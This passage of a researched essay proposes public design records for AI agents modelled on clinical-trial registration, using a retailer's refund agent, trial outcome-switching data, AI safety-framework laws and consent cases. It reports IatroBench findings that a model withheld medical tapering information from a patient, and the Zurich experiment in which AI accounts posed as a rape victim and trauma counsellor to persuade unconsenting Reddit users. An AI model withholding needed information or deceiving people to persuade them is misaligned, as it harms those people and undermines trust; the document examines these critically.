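The European Union's AI Act already provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, including those used in schools, law enforcement and worker management. According to the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, companies that develop or sell these systems must register them, and public bodies must register their use of them. The public can read the entries, except those for some security-related systems, which only supervisory authorities can see. Private companies that only use a high-risk system may register voluntarily, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A separate part of the law covers registering tests in real-world conditions.

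Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system files its contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the system's data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. The provider also files instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the law. Public bodies add summaries of their assessments of the system's effects on people's rights. The database resembles a product register more than a trial registry, because it records what a system is for and who is responsible for it but doesn't include a primary endpoint, an expected error rate or an analysis plan.

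Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can claim that a system in one of the listed high-risk areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must still register the system. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but the May 2026 agreement between the European Parliament and the EU's member governments restored it, according to the law firm CMS's *The EU’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of 8 July, calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

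Without the duty to register, a provider that wrongly decided it was exempt would not appear in the registry, and nobody could count how many others had done the same. The amending law kept the duty but removed two fields from these entries: a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption, and a list of the countries where the system was available. Providers must still document their reasons, and national authorities can ask to see them. The public can see which exemption a provider has claimed, but not the reasons.

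The start date for registration is unclear. The amending law delayed the main requirements for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the law did not change the separate article on registration, which could mean that the duty to register began on 2 August 2026. The same report found that registration appeared to have been delayed to the second half of 2027.

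The refund agent probably falls outside the database, because answering complaints about orders isn't one of the listed high-risk uses. If the retailer used the agent to decide which customers could buy on credit, the agent would probably have to appear there.

### Secrets, attackers, numbers and empty forms

Companies may object that registration would expose trade secrets. Confidential filing addresses this concern for a model's design, but it wouldn't help the retailer's customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a better rule for public records, under which a company may withhold details for a stated reason and period but can't hide that the record exists. The retailer can publish its purpose, refund limit and primary endpoint without revealing the agent's instructions. A rival might learn that the retailer expects to settle 92% of cases correctly, but that information is less valuable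 than most trade secrets.

The risk of helping attackers is harder to address. Staufer and colleagues considered whether their index might guide criminals to poorly protected agents, and replied that they had used only public information and disclosed no new weaknesses. The retailer can't say the same, because its record would contain new information. A fraudster who reads that the agent pays up to $200 without an employee's approval could make a false claim for $199. Fraudsters could also find the limit by trying a few claims of different sizes, so keeping it secret would provide only modest protection. The retailer should publish the limit, keep its fraud checks confidential and expect some extra attempts.

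The number of agents might also overwhelm a registry. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) predicts billions of agents that merge, split and vanish at machine speed. ClinicalTrials.gov, by comparison, took more than two decades to reach 500,000 studies. *How to Count AIs* replies that software could check an agent's credentials against a registry in milliseconds, much as computers already run billions of similar checks a day.

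Fast checks solve the problem of identity, but a design record doesn't do much good unless people read it. If companies filed a million records a year and an independent reviewer spent four hours on each, the work would take about 2,200 full-time reviewers. The registry can limit the number of records by asking for one per use instead of one per running copy. If the retailer started a fresh copy of its agent for every case, it would create 120,000 agents a year, but they would all have the same purpose, limits and owner and need only one record. Governments could also exempt agents that can't spend money, contact outsiders or make decisions about people. Expiry dates would remove the records of agents that nobody uses.

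The best-supported objection to registries is that filing becomes box-ticking. Drug companies and economists, for example, filed vague entries in their own registries. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite research on organisations that adopt respectable procedures and then ignore them. They propose requiring answers that are hard to fake with general statements, such as a person's name, a date and a number that someone else can measure. Registry software could reject a primary endpoint that lacked a number or a date, but a reviewer would have to judge whether the target was too easy. The registry would also need penalties for false or missing entries.

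### Who files for the refund agent

The supplier or the retailer could file the refund agent's record. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a "joint product". The supplier can't foresee every use of the agent, and the underlying model isn't open to the retailer for inspection. If both were responsible for the whole record, each could blame the other for a missing or misleading entry.

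Under European law, providers register AI systems and public bodies register their own use of them. This division is useful, but the boundary between the two roles isn't always clear. A company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the retailer commissioned the refund agent and ran it under its own brand, the retailer could be both the provider and the deployer.

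The retailer should file the design record because it chose the purpose, the $200 limit and the definition of a correctly settled case, and it can use customers' complaints to measure the results. The supplier should file a separate entry for the model and the platform, with a number that the retailer can cite. This entry would describe tests and known weaknesses that the retailer has no way of discovering. It would also log changes to the model, which the retailer now has to guess at from its weekly test results.

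A supplier that sold the same refund agent to 30 retailers could draft the record for all of them. Each retailer would still need to file its own version, because one might allow refunds of up to $50 and another up to $500. A shared draft would save small shops most of the work, but it would also make it easier to sign a record without reading it.

The retailer would file before the first live case, update the record whenever it made a planned change, and start a new one for any change outside the plan. Its record gains five entries:

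| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Registration | The public registry holds this record, its filing date and every earlier version. The agent includes the registration number in each email it sends. |
| Filer and owner | We, the retailer, file this record and are responsible for it. A named director owns the agent. If that person leaves, we will name a replacement within seven days. |
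| Supplier's entry | We give the number of the supplier's own entry, which identifies the model version and its known weaknesses. Our contract requires the supplier to log any change there before it takes effect. |
| Withheld information | We withhold the agent's instructions, the fraud checks and the stored cases to protect customers and prevent fraud. We will review this decision every six months. |
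| Expiry | This record expires after 12 months. The agent will stop on that date unless we have renewed the record. |

The retailer could forget or ignore the expiry date, but the payment company could enforce it by checking the registration number each day and cutting off the agent's access to money when the record expired.

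## Reporting deviations and checking the record

The payment company's software can check whether the refund agent's record has expired, but not whether the retailer measured what it promised to measure. Someone has to compare the record with the published results to find that out. In medicine, people who make this comparison often find changes the researchers never mentioned.

### How often trials depart from the registry

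*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) covers 27 studies that checked articles against registry entries. In the median study, 31% of trials had a primary outcome in the article that differed from the registered one. The middle half of the studies found rates between 17% and 45%, and most of the 27 had a moderate to high risk of bias.

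The median was higher, at 41%, in the studies that looked at outcomes registered prospectively. One likely reason is that researchers who register late already know which outcome they want to report. If they enter that one, the registry and the article will match even though nobody fixed the outcome in advance.

Readers can easily overlook a change in when researchers assess an outcome, because the outcome's name can stay the same. In one set of 79 trials of pain treatments, the timing of the primary outcome assessment differed from the registry entry in 38 trials.

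In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) took a random sample of trials published between 2011 and 2015 across all fields of medicine. Of the 559 trials they looked up, 170 had no usable registry entry. Researchers had registered 92 of these after the trial ended, given no clear primary outcome for 74, and never registered the other 4. Of the remaining 389, 130 (33%) had changed a primary outcome. Most often, the registered outcome was missing from the article or no longer labelled as primary.

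Chen and colleagues also found that reported benefits were 16% larger on average in trials with changed outcomes, as one would expect if researchers switched to outcomes that made the treatment look better. But the difference shrank to 4%, well within the range of chance, when Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two groups of patients. Those trials made up 31% of the trials with changed outcomes and 18% of the rest, and each can supply several comparisons. The evidence that researchers change outcomes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the changes exaggerate benefits.

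Researchers can have good reasons for a change, but readers can't judge those reasons unless they know about the change. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found switched primary outcomes in 23 of 101 trials, and none of the 23 articles mentioned the switch. They could tell whether the switch favoured statistically significant results in 16 cases, and it did in 6. In the other 10, the researchers would have lost little by declaring the change, so carelessness probably explains some of the omissions.

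### Missing results and unused fines

US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials.

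The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, accept that this may happen in a few cases. In their experience as lawyers, though, results usually go unreported because companies miss deadlines, staff leave or it is unclear who is responsible. Sometimes the company that ran the trial no longer exists.

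The FDA's best-known penalty is a fine of up to $10,000 a day. The agency normally sends a preliminary notice first and can follow it with a formal one. According to the FDA, the daily fine applies only if the sponsor hasn't corrected the violation within 30 days of the formal notice. A sponsor can therefore ignore the deadline for posting results, post them within 30 days of the formal notice and avoid the daily fine.

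Few sponsors reach that stage. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the latest noncompliance letters went to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October. When there had been only five formal notices, the campaign group UAEM wrote that the FDA had never fined anyone and that the notices had been highly successful in getting sponsors to report. If so, the FDA could probably obtain many of the missing results just by sending more notices.

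Outsiders do some of the checking instead. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials by sponsor and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. It can do this because the registry gives each trial's completion date. The refund agent's record has no equivalent date, since the retailer has promised to publish its results but hasn't said when.

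Fines also suit some sponsors better than others. Fagan, in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026), argues that they could work well against large companies, which have lawyers, control the data and may gain from hiding a failure. But a university team whose grant has run out may have nobody left to enter the results, which takes about 40 hours. Fagan proposes paying such teams $3,000 to $5,000 for each complete set of results, funded by charging insurers, drug companies and AI developers for bulk access to the data.

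A small shop with a refund agent is more like the university team than the drug company. Its supplier could build the record's counts into the software, so the shop would only have to check and publish them.

### Why deviations go unnoticed

Journal reviewers are in a good position to catch a switched outcome, because they read the article before publication and can ask for a correction. But *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. It also cites a 2025 study of articles in the *PLOS* journals, which suggests that very few editors and reviewers look at registrations.

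The main obstacle to checking is the work involved. A reviewer has to find the entry, choose the right version, and search two long documents for small differences in numbers and wording. Reviewers are usually unpaid and already have too much to read. Authors can miss deviations too, especially if they wrote the plan years earlier.

RegCheck is a free tool that uses a language model for part of this work. The user supplies a paper and a registration, or just the trial's ClinicalTrials.gov number, and chooses what to compare, such as the primary outcome or the sample size. The software splits both documents into short passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to each item. It then gives those passages to a language model, which labels each item as a deviation, no deviation or too little evidence to tell. RegCheck links each label to the original text so the user can check it.

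Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registered primary outcome is the change in a measure of blood sugar after 24 weeks, but the paper reports the proportion of patients who got below a certain level. RegCheck flags the change. It also flags that the researchers excluded patients with a kidney function score below 45, although the registered limit was 30, a difference a tired reviewer could easily miss. Finally, it flags that the trial stopped early with 212 of its 300 planned patients. The paper discloses that slow recruitment was the reason, so this deviation may be harmless, but a person has to judge that.

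Two people who pasted both documents into a chatbot instead of using RegCheck might get different answers. Cummins and colleagues cite a study in which trivial changes to a prompt's format shifted a model's accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 percentage points. RegCheck uses standard prompts. It also checks each item separately, so a mistake about the hypotheses is less likely to affect its assessment of the analysis.

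Nobody has yet published an accuracy rate for RegCheck. Its developers say that it is generally very accurate and has caught deviations they missed, but that such impressions can't replace a formal test. They plan to compare its results with those of human experts, and to plant known inconsistencies in artificial papers to see how many it finds. The comparison with experts is difficult because the experts disagree about what counts as a deviation.

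False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose a tool checks 11 items in each paper and wrongly flags one in ten of those that match. If its errors are independent, about 69% of papers with no deviations would still get at least one flag. Reviewers might soon learn to ignore the flags. An imperfect tool could still be an improvement, because checking a few quoted passages takes much less time than comparing two documents from scratch.

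The retailer could run a similar check on its own results before publishing them, and a customer group could repeat it afterwards. Both checks would reveal only differences between documents. If an employee had picked out easy cases for reviewers to grade, but the retailer reported a random sample as the record specified, neither check would detect the false report.

### A declared deviation table

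*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is a good example of how to report departures from a plan. The study tested whether six language models withhold medical information that people need. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a doctor a schedule for tapering a sedative but withheld it from a patient in the same situation. An AI scorer rated the harm from missing information from 0 to 4. Gringras registered eight hypotheses before collecting the main data. A table in the paper lists the plan for each one, what Gringras did instead, and how the two differ.

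One hypothesis was that every model's median harm score would be above 0.5. Gringras had registered a plan to average the scores for each scenario and leave out blank replies. The published analysis instead used individual replies and gave each blank one from GPT-5.2 the worst possible score, 4. In that analysis, the result was statistically significant for all six models. Under the registered plan, it was significant for all but GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08).

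A blank reply doesn't help a patient, so one can reasonably count it as harmful. However, nearly all the blank replies in the main run had reached the length limit Gringras set, so the test settings may have caused them. The paper reports both analyses, so readers can decide which they prefer.

The table also lists bigger departures. The plan excluded pilot data from the main analyses, but 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. Gringras had also planned to compare the AI scorer with doctors and revise its instructions if they agreed too little, but this check never took place. Only seven replies had scores from both the AI scorer and the doctors. The AI scorer gave them an average harm of 1.43, while the two doctors gave averages of 0.14 and 0.00. Seven replies are too few to establish that the AI scorer overstates harm, but the gap is a good reason to doubt the size of the harms the study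 reports.

Declaring these departures doesn't correct them. The paper's summary of results still lists the hypothesis about median harm as "Supported", with the less favourable analysis in a note underneath. But the declarations let a critic find the weak points in a few minutes, whereas readers of the 23 colorectal cancer articles would have had to search the registry themselves.

### When AI companies change their safety frameworks

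The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if they find any. Outsiders can compare a framework with what the company later does, as they can with a trial protocol. Two US states now regulate how companies may change these documents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the most powerful models. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

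New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, including the duty to publish and justify changes. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

Both laws are stricter than the trial regime in one way, because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own published plan. They are weaker on timing, because a company could relax a safeguard on the day it releases a model and explain the change a month later, when millions of people are already using the model. The laws also don't require anything like Gringras's table, in which a company would list each promise beside what it did.

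In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under California's law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

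A company can also face legal action under much older law for misleading promises to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean either company deceived anyone.

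The FTC's power would also cover the retailer. If the record promised that an employee would review every refused refund, and no employee did, customers could reasonably complain that the retailer had misled them. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, then seek fines if the company disobeys. It is also unlikely to spend much time on one retailer's $40 refunds.

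Legal powers are of little use if nobody can find out what a company did. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

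METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No comparison of public documents, by a person or by a tool like RegCheck, could have revealed this. METR could do this review because Anthropic gave it access, and companies with more to hide have less reason to do that.

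### A deviation rule for the refund agent

The refund agent's record already covers planned changes, such as a newer model from the same supplier, but it also needs a rule for any other changes. Suppose the agent hands the hardest fifth of its cases to employees. It settles 94% of the rest correctly, while 80% of the cases it hands over end correctly. Across all cases, the figure is about 91%, just below the retailer's forecast of 92%. If the retailer left out the cases that went to employees, it could announce 94% and say that the agent had beaten the forecast.

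There might be a sensible argument for leaving them out, since an employee made the final decision. The retailer should be free to make that argument, but only if it also reports the figure it originally promised alongside it.

The retailer also has to separate deviations from bad results. Settling 85% of cases correctly would be disappointing, and paying the wrong person would count as a harm, but neither would depart from the plan. Paying a customer $300 without an employee's approval would be a deviation, as would switching to a new version without first testing it on the stored cases.

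| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Changes we choose to make | We will log any change to this record before it takes effect, with our reasons. We will state whether the people who decided on it had seen any results. |
| Departures we discover | We will log each departure within seven days of discovering it, or within two days if the agent exceeded its permissions or a safeguard failed. The entry will give the date the departure began, the number of cases affected and what we did about it. |
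| Results | We will publish the results within 60 days of the end of the first three months. A table will set each promise in this record beside what we did. If we changed the primary endpoint or its analysis, we will also give the result calculated as registered. |
| Late results | If we miss that deadline, the payment company will stop the agent from paying refunds until we publish. Employees will pay them instead. |

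Sixty days should be enough. The last cases need 14 days to finish, and the reviewers then have 4,000 cases to grade, half of them from the period before the agent started. At five minutes each, that is about 333 hours, or a little over four weeks for two people. The one-year deadline for drug trials would be much too long for an agent whose model changes every six weeks.

The rule on late results avoids the main weakness of the US fines, because no official has to decide to send a notice. The payment company would have to agree to the rule, and the registry would have to tell the company when results were overdue.

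### Whether penalties would make records vaguer

If every departure from its design record led to a fine, a retailer's lawyers might replace "no more than $200 per case" with "modest refunds", which would be harder to break. Researchers can already protect themselves with vague wording. In Chen's sample, 74 trials lacked a clear primary outcome, so nobody could accuse the researchers of switching it. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex also shows how ambiguous wording can help a company, whether or not the ambiguity was deliberate.

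One way to reduce this temptation is to punish hidden departures but not declared ones. Suppose a registry fines a retailer $50,000 for hiding a departure but catches only one in ten. Hiding then costs $5,000 on average. A retailer that cared only about money would hide a departure if the registry charged $10,000 for declaring it, but would declare it if declaring were free. Some declared departures would still deserve a penalty under other laws, for example if the retailer had knowingly switched off its fraud checks and customers had lost money.

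The registry shouldn't fine retailers for missing their forecasts either. A retailer facing a fine for falling short of 92% would forecast 80%, and the public would learn less about what it really expected.

Vague wording still helps a retailer under these rules, because a retailer that promises nothing definite can avoid even the fine for hiding a departure. The best time to deal with this is before the agent starts work, when the named reviewer reads the record. For each entry, the reviewer can ask what would break it. An agent that pays $201 without approval breaks a limit of $200 per case. Nobody can say what would break a promise of "modest refunds", so the reviewer should object to it.

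## Consent: who is exposed to an agent and who agreed

The named reviewer will read all of the refund agent's record, but the 10,000 or so customers who write in each month probably won't read any of it. The retailer doesn't plan to ask these customers whether they want an AI system to handle their complaints. Drug researchers, by contrast, normally need each patient's agreement before giving them the drug.

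### What consent adds to a registered trial

When patients sign a consent form, the researchers know who is in the trial. The patients know what the researchers will do and what could go wrong, and they can refuse, or leave later without losing their ordinary care. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the usual conditions for valid consent: the person must be capable of deciding, have enough information and be free from pressure.

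Trial registration supplements ethics review and patient consent. An ethics committee judges whether a trial's risks are acceptable, each patient decides whether to accept them, and the registry lets outsiders check the results. If a company copied only the registry, it would protect people who read about its agent, but nobody would review the risks for the people who deal with the agent or ask whether they accept them.

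Consent also works best when researchers can say what a person is agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that AI makes this difficult, mainly because of how developers use personal data. A voice actor who records samples for audiobooks can't foresee everything a model might later say in that voice, and can't easily get the recordings out of a trained model. The refund agent raises a milder version of the problem, because a customer who agreed to deal with it in January could be dealing with a different model by March. The customer can leave much more easily than the voice actor, though, because an employee can take over the case.

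### Customers, recipients and strangers

Someone who asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room is its user. The hotel clerk who has to answer the assistant's emails is a third party, because the clerk neither deployed the assistant nor chose to use it. Customers of a retailer that uses an agent are also third parties, though they may look like users, because the retailer chose the agent and they chose only the retailer.

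| Person | How the refund agent could affect them | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who writes in | Pays, refuses or misreads the claim | The shop's terms of sale, perhaps before the agent existed |
| Person who received the order as a gift | Reads their name and address | Nothing |
| Courier | Accepts a false claim that a parcel never arrived | A delivery contract that may not mention the agent |
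| Stranger | Emails them another customer's details by mistake | Nothing |

Terms of service reach only some of these people, and they give even customers little choice. If a shop's terms say that it "may use automated tools", a customer who needs a refund on a coat still has to get it from that shop.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". The researchers withheld their names but described the study in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

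Their software chose new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models received only the post. In the personalization condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the software generated 16 replies, a model picked the best through a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours. The researchers said one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

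The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. The AI comments won a delta 17% of the time in the generic condition, 18% with personalization and 9% in the community-aligned condition, compared with about 3% for human comments.

The gap is large, but the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and the human figure includes people who may have made little effort. Leaving out 55% of the posts could also distort the rates, for example if people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though the comment count may include follow-up replies. The rates were almost the same with and without the most intrusive part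 of the design, guessing people's personal characteristics.

Many of the comments relied on invented identities or experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments after their release, and checked a sample of the labels themselves. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity or experience. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

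Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part or knew about the experiment. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, so members who had read them had reason to expect human replies. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions to the model that profiled members, which included the false statement "The users participating in this study have provided informed consent".

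The researchers told the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told members on April 26. Someone who had argued with one of the accounts in November therefore didn't find out for at least five months, and anyone who had stopped visiting the forum might never have heard.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher, but told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights and posed minimal risks. The researchers later decided not to publish.

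### Approval, preregistration and a disputed change

According to the abstract, the study had ethics approval and a preregistration. But Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the ethics committee reviewed the study in April 2024 and found it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers still broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The committee's advice wasn't binding, and neither are the objections of the refund agent's reviewer.

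The moderators also accused the researchers of changing the design without permission. In *META*, CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones during the experiment without consulting the committee again. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* states this as fact, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it is true.

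The university confirmed only that the study belonged to a project on "value-based political discourse", which leaves open whether the committee had seen a plan to profile people. Retraction Watch said it was unclear whether the researchers had changed their approach. According to The Decoder, the preregistration included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive, so personalization was part of the registered plan at some point.

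The committee may not have had a detailed design to approve. The moderators' post quotes the researchers citing a provision that lets applicants submit a group of studies before settling the details of each. If the committee approved the study that way, the researchers could have added personalization later without contradicting their application. They may instead have made a change that needed approval and didn't get it, but nobody has publicly established that. If a registry held dated copies of the approved application and the preregistration, a reader could probably settle the question in a few minutes.

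The preregistration helped outsiders check the researchers' account afterwards, but it didn't warn the people on the forum, who had no reason to look for it. The same will be true of design records. A journalist or regulator may search a public registry, but a customer with a missing parcel won't, so the retailer can't treat its entry as notice to customers.

### Whether the researchers could have asked

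According to a Washington Post report, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), the researchers argued that asking for consent first would have ruined the experiment, because studies with consent can't show how people behave when they don't suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them. This is a serious argument, since real propagandists won't disclose what they are doing.

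But people can consent to a study without knowing everything about it. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and researchers corrected the false claims before participants left.

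Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied covert persuasion with participants' consent, under conditions closer to those the Zurich researchers wanted. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot in daily life and told them that they might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. They would have missed this result in a short laboratory conversation.

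Asking for consent did limit what the study could show. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The participants were more politically engaged than voters in general, and they knew they were in a study. A private chatbot also differs from a public debate. The Zurich researchers could have asked the moderators to let members sign up for a period in which some replies would come from AI, without saying which ones. That test would have been less natural than the one they ran, but still useful.

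The moderators say they would have refused the study as designed. Permission means little if researchers can skip asking whenever they expect to be refused.

### When medicine does without individual consent

Medicine's exceptions to consent are a better model for agents than the ordinary trial. In a 2025 Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes when researchers may proceed without consent. The study should carry only the kind of risk people face in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

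Hurst thinks the invented trauma therapist probably took the Reddit experiment out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen it. The refund agent has a stronger claim to being low-risk, because customers already face the chance that a shop will wrongly refuse them $40. But not telling customers about the agent is harder to justify as necessary, because the retailer could easily add a sentence to an email, even if asking 10,000 people a month for consent is impractical.

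Emergency research has a stricter exception to consent. US rules let researchers test a treatment on people who can't consent, for example after a cardiac arrest, if the condition threatens their lives, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients themselves might benefit. The researchers must first consult the local community and publicly announce the trial. They must also tell patients or their families about it as soon as they can. Some trials have offered bracelets that residents can wear to opt out.

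The reason for that exception doesn't apply to the refund agent, since its customers are conscious and communicating by email. The replacements for consent could still be useful. A hospital system that wanted an agent to phone emergency contacts couldn't ask every contact in advance, but it could consult local patients' groups and publicise the plan.

Consulting a community requires someone who can speak for it. Hurst compares the Reddit moderators to a school's administration, which researchers would approach before studying its pupils. PRIM&R's *Discussion Guide and Transcript* mentions a research approval process at the "Indian Country" forum on Reddit, and the r/ChangeMyView moderators have said they are happy to help researchers who ask first. However, a representative who can let researchers in cannot necessarily accept risks on behalf of every member. The retailer's customers have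 no moderator, and the nearest equivalent, a consumer group, would represent them only loosely.

Some trials randomise whole clinics or wards because the treatment can't be confined to individuals. If a hospital tests a new disinfectant on half its wards, a patient can't easily opt out. A manager gives permission for the ward, and patients may learn about the trial from a notice. A retailer that switches on an agent for every customer is in a similar position, except that it could still offer an employee to any customer who asks.

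### An AI aid in Nairobi clinics

The closest medical example is the deployment of AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red warning if it finds a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Penda randomised clinicians rather than whole clinics because different clinics serve different kinds of patients.

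Patients didn't consent specifically to the AI. Penda's general consent form asked them to allow research on their records, with identifying details removed, and to accept follow-up calls. They had agreed in 40,745 of the 52,409 eligible visits, and they could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended. The ethics committee decided this was enough because patients received the same care they would have received during the rollout anyway.

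Korom and colleagues left the other 11,664 visits out of the analysis, but roughly half were presumably with a clinician who had the tool, since Penda assigned it by clinician. Patients could use the form to keep their records out of the study, but not to refuse the use of AI in their visit. The tool also processed the notes of clinicians in the comparison group, without showing them its warnings, so that researchers could compare the two groups.

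Penda had good reasons to think the risk was low. It had reviewed 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice, and clinicians still made every decision. The results were also encouraging. Independent doctors who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

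Penda is therefore a precedent for deploying AI without asking each person's permission, but its patients had much more protection than the retailer plans for its customers. Kenyan health authorities and an ethics committee approved the study, and the AI's advice reached patients only through a clinician. Much less is at stake in a refund, but the refund agent replies to customers directly, and nobody checks most of its decisions before they take effect.

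### Why ordinary products need no consent

A retailer doesn't ask its customers' permission before it hires a clerk or changes its phone menu, and it might reasonably claim that it doesn't need their permission to use an AI agent either. Trial participants accept a risk partly to benefit future patients, whereas customers seeking a refund only want their money back. The retailer owes them the same refund whether a person or an agent makes the decision. Asking for consent would also add a form to a simple complaint, and most people would probably click "yes" without reading it.

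On consent, this argument is convincing for the refund agent, but less so when a company uses people mainly to learn something. The researchers on r/ChangeMyView wanted to find out whether AI could change members' minds, and the members weren't buying anything from them. The European Union's AI Act accordingly requires consent for some real-world tests of AI. If the retailer had employees keep handling refunds for a random tenth of customers to get a fairer comparison, it would also be running an experiment, though a low-risk one that a clear notice could probably cover.

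Ordinary products come with other protections for people who never chose them. Pedestrians don't consent to a new model of car, but the manufacturer has to meet safety standards, and an injured pedestrian can claim compensation. A stranger whose details the refund agent sends to the wrong address needs similar protection, because the retailer can't know in advance whose consent to ask for.

### Notice and a way out

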